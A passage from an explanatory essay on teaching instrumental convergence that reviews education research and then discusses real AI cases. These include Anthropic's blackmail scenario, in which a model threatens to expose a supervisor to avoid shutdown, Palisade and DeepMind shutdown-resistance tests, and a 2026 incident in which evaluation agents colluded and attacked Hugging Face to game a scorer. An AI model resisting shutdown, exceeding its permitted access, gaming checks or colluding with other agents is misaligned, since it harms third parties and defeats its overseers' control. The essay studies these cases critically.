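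One experiment was more favourable to human wording. In *Discovering the World of Viruses* (Menendez, Richardson and colleagues, 2024), children aged 5 to 8 read a picture book about COVID-19 at home with a parent or other caregiver. One version was realistic, another gave the same information with human or animal-like words and pictures for the virus, and a control version showed only the visible side of illness. Children learned much more from the first two than from the control, and about equally from each. Those who read about the humanised virus also said they were less afraid of viruses.

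Menendez and colleagues suggest why thinking of something as an agent might help children learn about viruses but mislead them about evolution. Some children think of germs as specks of dirt that they can wipe off a knife with a napkin. Thinking of a virus as active brings these children closer to understanding that viruses attach to cells and replicate. But thinking of animals as wanting to change reinforces the mistake that a teacher of evolution is trying to correct.

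If that is right, the best wording for AI depends on what the learner already believes. Active verbs might help someone who thinks a machine can only follow orders and hasn't yet pictured it choosing between plans, but they might harm someone who already expects a villain. A teacher can find out what the class believes by asking, before explaining anything, why a machine might resist being switched off.

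Fear is a poor guide to whether the wording has worked. The children were less afraid of the humanised virus, but Menendez and colleagues also cite research on adults in which human wording made viruses seem more dangerous. The wider evidence on learning is also mixed. Two meta-analyses, which pool results from many studies, found that humanised material helped learning and motivation, but several experiments they didn't include found that it made children learn less.

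### Stating the error and rejecting it

A teacher who knows what the class wrongly believes can address it with a *refutation text*, a passage that states a common error, says it is wrong, and gives the correct account, often with an explanation. *Examining the impact of text style and epistemic beliefs on conceptual change* includes an example that says many people think red stars are hotter than blue ones because they associate red with fire, that astronomers have found this to be inaccurate, and that blue stars are the hottest. The ordinary text used for comparison doesn't mention the mistake.

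Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues (2024), in *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions*, combined 76 studies with 10,265 participants. Readers of refutation texts held more accurate beliefs than readers of other texts on the same content, by 0.37 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's scores vary). The advantage was 0.36 in the studies that also accounted for prior beliefs. If scores follow a bell curve, an advantage of 0.37 means that about 64 percent of people who read the refutation score higher than the average reader of the other text, compared with 50 percent if the texts worked equally well.

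This is a useful gain from two extra sentences. It also seems fairly general, since Danielson and colleagues examined 26 features, such as the subject, the readers' age and the length of the text, and found none that reliably changed the gain.

Refutation texts didn't reliably change readers' attitudes or emotions, though only seven studies measured each of these. This isn't a problem for a teacher whose aim is understanding. A learner might stop thinking that the argument is about hatred without becoming more or less worried about AI.

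#### Does repeating the error strengthen it?

When a teacher mentions an error to reject it, learners may remember the error and forget the rejection. Researchers call this the familiarity backfire effect. For example, someone who had never imagined a hateful machine might get the idea from a sentence denying that machines are hateful. Danielson and colleagues also describe an "overkill" effect, in which too many counterarguments make a correction too complicated, and a "worldview" effect, in which people defend an error because it supports something central to their identity.

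They report that Lewandowsky and colleagues, who first listed the three effects, consider them rare and small. Their own results fit that view. In the ten studies that measured belief in the errors themselves, refutation reduced it by 0.38 of a standard deviation compared with other texts. If repeating an error usually strengthened it, belief should have gone up. The average could still hide a few readers who picked up the error from the text. Only people who started with accurate beliefs could do that, and the benefit was not reliably different in studies that had screened them out. This is only mildly reassuring, because a small difference would be hard to detect.

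The benefit of refutation texts also fades. In *An Attempt to Correct Erroneous Ideas Among Teacher Education Students*, the texts reduced future teachers' belief in common myths about education, but the effect had shrunk significantly after thirty days. A course that addresses the misreading that instrumental convergence implies malice in week 1 should probably return to it in week 5.

A short text may also be unable to correct some errors. Danielson and colleagues write that single propositions are easier to change than ideas that support much of a person's other knowledge, and that those ideas may need longer and more interactive teaching. "The argument says AI will hate us" is a single proposition. A learner who also holds the more basic belief that anything with a goal must have feelings about it may accept the correction about hatred, but then assume the AI will be greedy or afraid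 instead.

### Using one analogy to correct another

The *Science Teaching Series* from California State University, Northridge sets out the steps most often recommended for teaching with an analogy, which come from Glynn, Duit and Thiele. The teacher introduces the new idea, reviews the familiar case, picks out the relevant features of both and matches them up. She then says where the comparison breaks down before drawing conclusions.

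Teachers can use a structured tool for designing analogies and still overlook human motives in their examples. *Improving University Life Science Instruction with Analogies* examined teaching plans by 75 graduate teaching assistants whose course had given them such a tool. Most used it systematically, but some of their analogies still contained anthropomorphic logic that they hadn't addressed.

Saying where an analogy breaks down may not be enough. *Multiple Analogies for Complex Concepts* (Spiro, Feltovich and colleagues, 1988) examined the mistakes of medical students who had learned about blood flow by comparing blood vessels to household pipes. Pipes are rigid and the pressure in them is steady, whereas blood vessels stretch and the heart pumps in beats. The students knew that vessels stretch, and most had seen a complete account of the subject, but they still tended to ignore the ways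 in which stretching and pulsing oppose the flow, or to explain them as if the only obstacle were a narrow pipe.

A learner can make the same kind of mistake about AI. Someone may know that a coffee robot isn't alive and still expect it to resist being switched off after it has delivered the coffee, as a living thing would. A teacher can reveal this mistake by asking what the robot will do after the delivery, but not by asking whether it is alive.

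Spiro and colleagues also found that technical terms with everyday meanings can mislead students. Doctors call a stretchy vessel "compliant", and some students concluded that the vessel surrendered to the blood or willingly obeyed orders from the nervous system. Newcomers could misunderstand "drive" and "power-seeking" in the same way.

Their remedy is to add a second analogy that corrects the first one's error. Textbooks compare the force-producing parts of a muscle fibre to a crew of rowers, which illustrates the pulling well but wrongly suggests that the parts all pull in time. If the textbook only adds a warning about the timing, students tend to forget it and remember just the rowers. They are more likely to remember a second vivid picture along with the first.

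The evidence for this comes from open-ended discussions with medical students, not from a trial comparing one analogy with several. Spiro and colleagues were also writing about people past the beginner's stage, and they accept that too much complexity too early can confuse learners. So newcomers to instrumental convergence probably need two examples rather than six.

Experiments on problem solving give another reason to use two examples. In the best-known version, people have to work out how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays when any ray strong enough to do so would also damage the healthy tissue around it. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Some participants had first read about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers down different roads at the same time (Gray and Holyoak, 2021, *Teaching by Analogy*). Gick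 and Holyoak (1983) found that adding a statement of the principle, or a diagram, to a single story did little to help people apply it to a new problem. When people read two stories and described what the stories had in common, they often worked out the principle, and adding a statement or diagram then helped a great deal.

Comparing examples suits instrumental convergence particularly well, because the thesis is about what different goals have in common. A single example can show only that a subgoal helps with one goal. A teacher who gives two examples can ask the class what they have in common before explaining it.

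### A sample passage

Here is how a teacher might combine these findings for people who expect the argument to be about hatred, using the chess engine and the lifeboat charity as examples.

The worry about advanced AI starts from the fact that some things help with a great many goals. A machine that plans may have a reason to secure those things even if its own goal is harmless, and its plan could hurt people who are in the way. Many people think the worry is that machines will come to hate us, but the argument doesn't depend on hatred. A chess engine moves its rook out of danger because the rook improves its chances of winning, and it has no feelings about the rook or about you. But chess has an opponent, which many tasks don't, and the engine plans only moves on a board. A lifeboat charity has no opponent and plans for the wider world, saving money because its boats will need fuel next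 year. But a charity consists of people with consciences, and a machine may have nothing similar to hold it back. These reasons for keeping things don't always hold, since the engine will give up its queen to win the game, and a charity that is about to finish its work has little use for savings. Whether a machine would resist being switched off therefore depends on what its goal is, whether being switched off would get in the way, and what might outweigh that.

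The first paragraph refutes a misconception. It names only one error, to avoid overkill, so a class that expects machines to have a survival instinct would need a different opening sentence. The engine has no feelings, so that example counters the impression that saving things up must come from prudence or greed. The charity example counters the impression that there must be an enemy. The verb "plans" stays because it is accurate here, although a biology teacher would remove it from a sentence about evolution.

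Nobody has tested this passage on newcomers. The research behind it covered subjects such as animals, viruses, stars and blood flow, so applying the results to AI is an inference. That inference could fail because experts still disagree about how far instrumental convergence goes, whereas scientists agree about which stars are hottest. A refutation text states flatly that the reader is wrong. A teacher can fairly do that to someone who thinks the argument is about hatred, since anyone can check by reading the argument, but not to a student who understands it and doubts that instrumental convergence leads to catastrophe.

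## Using the behaviour of real AI systems as examples

Examples such as chess engines and lifeboat charities don't move some listeners, because neither is the kind of machine people worry about. For this reason, a staff member at Palisade Research, which tests AI systems and shows the results to non-experts, once asked colleagues for demonstrations of instrumental convergence. Listeners could sometimes follow the thought experiments but didn't find them real, and they reacted quite differently to a report of what an actual system had done.

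A real case shows learners that such behaviour is possible, but it is harder to interpret than an invented one. Someone who makes up an example about a coffee-fetching robot can decide what the robot's goal is, but nobody can be as sure why a language model did something. Researchers disagree about the two best-known cases.

### Blackmail in an invented office

In June 2025 Anthropic, which makes Claude, published *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of tests on its own and other companies' models. Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes the most famous one. Claude had access to a fictional company's emails, and could work out from them that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic adds in its article that it knew of no such case outside tests. Hou and colleagues gave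 this article to some participants in their wording experiment.

The rate of harmful behaviour varies widely with the model and its training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from Anthropic, reports that Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option 22 percent of the time, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Extra training reduced an experimental model's blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero.

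All these rates come from scenarios that researchers built to elicit the behaviour they were measuring. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), a critique from the UK AI Security Institute, points out that by Anthropic's own account the blackmail scenario closed off other ways of meeting the goal and put the model under strong pressure. The blackmail rate therefore measures how often a model blackmails someone under those conditions. An office manager can't use it to predict how often an AI assistant will do so at work.

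Later results need the same care. The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since October 2025 has scored zero on the evaluation. But Kutasov and colleagues say that Anthropic trained both Haiku 4.5, the first of those models, and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the test. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training, so its near-zero blackmail rate was a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

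In a small replication for *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), every model refused to take part in a corporate espionage scenario, and most responses to the blackmail scenario were either refusals or cut off by the length limit. The paper calls for harder and less public scenarios, which is sensible because models may have been trained on accounts of the famous ones.

### Switching off a model in the middle of a quiz

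Palisade tested whether models would resist shutdown in a scenario with no affair and no victim. It gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. A model counted as resisting if it managed to keep answering. According to Thorstad, three of the most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted between 88 and 95 percent of the time. When the instructions told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. When Grok 4 was told that shutdown took priority over any other instruction, its rate fell to 2 percent.

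*Existential Indifference* (2026) gives a much higher figure for Palisade's work, up to 97 percent even when the model was explicitly told not to interfere. The two accounts may describe different versions of the test, since Palisade varied the wording of the instruction and where it appeared. A teacher who quotes either number should say which instruction the model received.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports a similar experiment, first with the company's own model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers ran each version 1,000 times.

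| Version of the test | Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning, with an instruction to comply | 84% |
| Clear statement that shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% |
| The same, plus news that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

The researchers counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including an attempt to hand in the answers early, so the 7 percent doesn't mean that Gemini sabotaged the other 93 percent of runs. Palisade counted only successful sabotage. Similarly, 100 percent compliance in a test doesn't mean that a model never resists. If a model resisted three times in a thousand, about one in twenty sets of 1,000 runs would still contain no resistance, and Google DeepMind acknowledges that a larger sample might reveal some.

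OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, over 500 runs each. The researchers concluded that the models had faced conflicting instructions and were trying to finish what they took to be the main task. They found more evidence of accident risk than of a model with its own agenda, though they didn't rule out a mild preference for staying on.

Gemini's written reasoning fits this. When it failed to comply in the first version, it raised the possibility in a third of runs that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. With the advance warning, it did so in 89 percent of the remaining failures. A commenter objected that the warning wasn't very ambiguous, since someone taking a maths quiz who has been told to let a visitor take their pen doesn't hide the pen. One of the researchers replied that an escape room was a closer comparison, because a player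 who hears a voice announce that taking the key will end the game may suspect that getting round the announcement is the puzzle.

Thorstad argues that these results give little support to fears of catastrophe. He notes that the resistance harmed nobody, that this was one study of one task, that clearer instructions removed the effect, and that the problem was largely with Grok 4. His point about Grok 4 holds only for the versions of the test that told models to allow the shutdown, because o3 and GPT-5 also resisted in nearly every run without that instruction.

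*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports that Palisade also found some resistance in a December 2025 test with a robot. It argues that the differences between companies' models point to particular training choices rather than something inherent in language models. If so, the tests are also evidence against the inevitability misreading.

#### Does a finished task settle it?

The last row of the table is the most useful for a lesson on instrumental convergence. The models stopped resisting shutdown once they had handed in their answers, just as the coffee robot has no reason to guard its switch after delivering the coffee. This counts against a survival drive, but it fits equally well with the models resisting as a means to finish the task and with their being confused by conflicting instructions. Finishing the task removes both the reason to stay on and the conflict between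 the instructions.

A critic made much the same point in the comments on Google DeepMind's post. On this view, the models recognised that avoiding shutdown would help with the task, but didn't treat that as a strong enough reason to override an explicit instruction. This is the fifth step of the argument, where something else outweighs the instrumental reason.

One of the researchers replied by distinguishing "narrow" from "general" instrumental convergence. In the narrow kind, a model resists shutdown because it would interrupt the current task. In the general kind, training has left the model inclined to preserve itself whenever it has the choice. The researcher thought the narrow kind, together with ordinary instruction-following, explained all the results. The critic had meant only the narrow kind all along, and said that a model that worked out the same subgoal afresh for every task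 would be dangerous enough.

Newcomers should know that "general" here means something close to a drive, and that Bostrom's thesis needs only the narrow kind, repeated across many goals. The real disagreement between the researcher and the critic was about control. The researcher thought that people who can set a model's goal in each session can also tell it that allowing itself to be switched off always takes priority. The critic expected such instructions to fail as models take on longer tasks, because nobody can list every harmful subgoal in advance.

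One of Palisade's researchers has written that the models' resistance to shutdown comes substantially from something like a drive to complete tasks, and that the group never claimed it came from a general wish to survive.

### Washoe, Koko and Nim

Summerfield and colleagues compare research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people don't want, with attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s. A chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", which seemed to show that she could combine words. Francine Patterson, who called herself the mother of a gorilla named Koko, announced that language no longer belonged only to humans. Then Herb Terrace recorded every session with his chimpanzee, Nim, and counted the signs. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, and that Nim mostly made signs in no particular order until he got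 an orange.

They see the same habits in the newer research, which they say relies on striking anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, doesn't clearly define scheming, and describes the results in the language of human motives. One of their examples is a story that teachers may well have repeated, in which GPT-4 pretended to be blind so that a worker hired online would solve a test designed to keep out bots. A researcher had suggested using the hiring site, and also did the web browsing because GPT-4 couldn't.

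One objection to the shutdown tests is that a model instructed both to finish a task and to shut down may waver between the two, as it might if told to recommend one dessert and also told that another was better. Nobody would see wavering over desserts as a threat to humanity. The dessert test would be a good control, but the cases aren't equivalent, because only shutdown would prevent the model from finishing its task. Someone would have to run both tests to find out whether that difference matters.

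Summerfield and colleagues say they want better methods because they take the danger seriously. They also answer the objection that one alarming case is enough when the stakes are high. If a tennis player calls a good serve out, they argue, you need to see more of her calls to know whether she cheats or made a mistake. They are right that one case isn't enough to show how often a behaviour occurs or why, but a teacher can still use a single well-documented case to show that the behaviour is possible.

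Even these careful critics overstate the thesis, much as Field's glossary did, by describing it as the idea that gathering power is the best way to satisfy "whatever objective a model is given".

### Three readings of the same act

A learner who hears that a model threatened a supervisor can explain it in at least three ways.

On the means-to-ends reading, the model had a task, predicted that shutdown would prevent it, and chose a way to avoid shutdown. What models wrote in the blackmail test often fits this reading. One model with the goal of serving American interests wrote that being decommissioned "would permanently end that capability". After Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on giving thoughtful advice about ethical dilemmas, it still wrote out how blackmail might stop the shutdown. But it also wrote about the supervisor's privacy and management's right to decide, and it accepted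 the shutdown. Together, the two passages work well in class to show that a model can describe a reason to resist shutdown and still not act on it. They are weaker as evidence of why the models acted as they did, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

On the imitation reading, the model continued a familiar kind of story. Kutasov and colleagues favour a version of this reading. They think Claude's safety training, which consisted mostly of ordinary chats, hadn't prepared it for situations where it could use tools, so it treated the prompt as the opening of a drama and acted as AIs in such dramas do. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude. Training an experimental model on invented stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the harmful behaviour, although the stories weren't about blackmail.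 This result supports the imitation reading but doesn't establish it, since the stories may also have given the model considerations that outweighed its reason to resist.

Summerfield and colleagues compare the model to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly without being inclined to break anyone's kneecaps. The comparison is helpful, but a model with access to real email would actually send the threat, even if it were playing a role. The Jerusalem Post, citing TechCrunch, reports that models behaved more dangerously when they concluded the situation was real, which counts against the view that they were only playing along with a test.

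On the ambiguity reading, the model didn't know which instruction took priority. This explains the shutdown tests well, but it explains blackmail less well because, according to the same report, models in those tests frequently disobeyed explicit instructions not to cause harm. A commenter on the DeepMind post noted that Anthropic's models seemed to resist replacement even when they had no specific goal. If so, neither conflicting instructions nor an assigned task can be the whole explanation.

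The readings can be true at the same time. A model might imitate a fictional AI that reasons from means to ends, and might do so only when its instructions leave room for that behaviour. But the readings predict different results if researchers change one factor at a time.

| Change to the test | Means to ends | Imitation | Ambiguous instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another system will finish the task just as well | Resistance mostly stops | Little change if the scene is still dramatic | Little change if the priorities are still unclear |
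| The AI has another name, or the scene is duller | Little change | Large change | Little change |
| The instructions say clearly what comes first | Depends on how much weight obedience has | Little change if the scene is still dramatic | Resistance stops |

Telling the model that a capable replacement will take over is the most informative change for this subject. Google DeepMind did tell models that a newer one would replace them, but only alongside the clear instructions, when there was no resistance left to reduce. The researchers meant this to provoke any survival instinct, but it might have given a model that pursued only its task less reason to resist.

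*Existential Indifference* describes another promising test from 2026. A model judges whether one piece of software should replace another, sometimes playing the old system and sometimes the candidate. If it invents costs of switching when it is the old system and dismisses the same costs when it is the candidate, it is favouring whichever side it is on. The test could reveal a preference for staying in place that no task explains, though a model could have picked up that preference from stories.

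### "Blackmail" in a headline

The word "blackmail" is accurate, since the model did threaten to reveal a secret unless it got its way. But people usually think of a blackmailer as a nasty person who enjoys having power over someone. A headline is too short to mention the invented company, the assigned goal or the lack of alternatives, so readers supply a motive themselves, most obviously malice.

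Slashdot's *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts*, which takes its headline from TechCrunch, shows how easily a real example can imply malice. "Evil" describes the fictional AIs in internet text that Anthropic considers the original source of the behaviour. This explanation doesn't require Claude to be malicious, but a reader who only glances at the headline sees "evil", "AI" and "Claude's blackmail attempts" together and may conclude that Claude was.

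A teacher could ask the class to rewrite it. One version might be "In a test with invented emails, an AI threatened to expose an affair so that it could continue its task." This is duller, but it includes the set-up and a possible motive. It also presents the means-to-ends reading as fact, and a sharp student may object to that. If the imitation reading is right, a system could even act out a spiteful character, but instrumental convergence wouldn't be the reason.

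### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents caused harm outside a test scenario. OpenAI was evaluating the agents on computer security tasks and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

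They judged that the agents seemed more interested in understanding how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked than in stealing the answers. The makers of the evaluation had unintentionally given many agents tasks that could not be completed in the intended way. These agents looked for other ways to get a passing score and hoped that information held by Hugging Face would help. Much of their effort was pointless because they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers.

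This is a strong example of harm without apparent malice. According to METR, the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the shared project and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Neither reason requires hostility to Hugging Face. Teachers can also use the incident to correct the opposite mistake of assuming that a machine without malice must be harmless.

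The agents' behaviour also fits badly with a survival instinct. Some ran experiments that risked ruining their own runs so that others could learn from the result, and several did crash or end their runs this way. An agent that cared above all about continuing would have left those experiments to others.

Not every agent joined. One refused because it judged the activity malicious, and students inclined to think that instrumental convergence makes such behaviour inevitable should hear about it. The participation rate depends on which agents are counted. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents already active on the message board before the attack took part, compared with about 58 percent of all the agents that used the board that week. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so at most a few percent of the total took part, but most of the others never found the board and so were never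 invited.

#### One subgoal or convergence?

Suppose hundreds of students sit different exam papers, many with impossible questions, and break into an office to find out how the examiners mark. They all want marks, so the break-in shows that a subgoal can spread among people who have different questions but the same goal. It doesn't show that people with different goals, such as a novelist, a gardener and a train driver, would also break in.

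The agents were in a similar position. They had different programs to work on, but all their tasks came from one evaluation, and about 95 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of one model. Learning how the scorer worked is a subgoal of passing that evaluation. The agents also gathered things that are useful for many other goals, such as information, access to other computers and help from other agents, which are closer to the subgoals Omohundro and Bostrom list. Even so, the incident shows only one kind of goal leading to several familiar subgoals. To show convergence, researchers would need agents with unrelated goals, such as translating a novel and planning a bus timetable, that sought the same things when those things would help.

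The cause is also uncertain. One researcher noted that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, and they may have taken requests from other agents as instructions. METR didn't investigate how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern, and it relied heavily on AI systems to read the records. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators of such incidents to check whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. This would help distinguish agents that worked out for themselves that the scorer mattered from agents that had learned in training to game scorers.

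### What to tell learners about any such case

A teacher who uses a real system as an example should describe the set-up, give the rate and offer at least one rival explanation. This needn't take long. For the shutdown test, she might put it like this:

Researchers gave an AI model some maths problems and an instruction to let itself be shut down if a warning appeared. When the warning came, the model complied at once in 84 percent of 1,000 runs. In the rest it did something else first, such as looking at the shutdown program or trying to disable it. The model may have inferred that it couldn't finish the problems if it was off, or the instructions may have left unclear which one mattered more. When the researchers made that clear, the model complied every time, which supports the second explanation.

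The passage describes what the model did without claiming that it wanted to live. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) is similarly careful in describing a test in which a small model chooses between KEEP and STOP. It calls choosing KEEP a "self-preservation-like response" and adds that this doesn't demonstrate a motive or an intention.

Students with some programming experience can run a test themselves. One participant in a BlueDot Impact project sprint in December 2025 set out to reproduce Palisade's experiment within a week. Students would probably learn more about the rival explanations by editing one sentence of the instructions and seeing the rate change than by listening to a lecture.

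Before giving the result, the teacher can ask students to predict what the model did when the shutdown notice came after it had handed in its answers. A student who imagines a machine afraid of death will expect it to resist, and can then compare that prediction with the 1,000 runs, in which the model complied every time.
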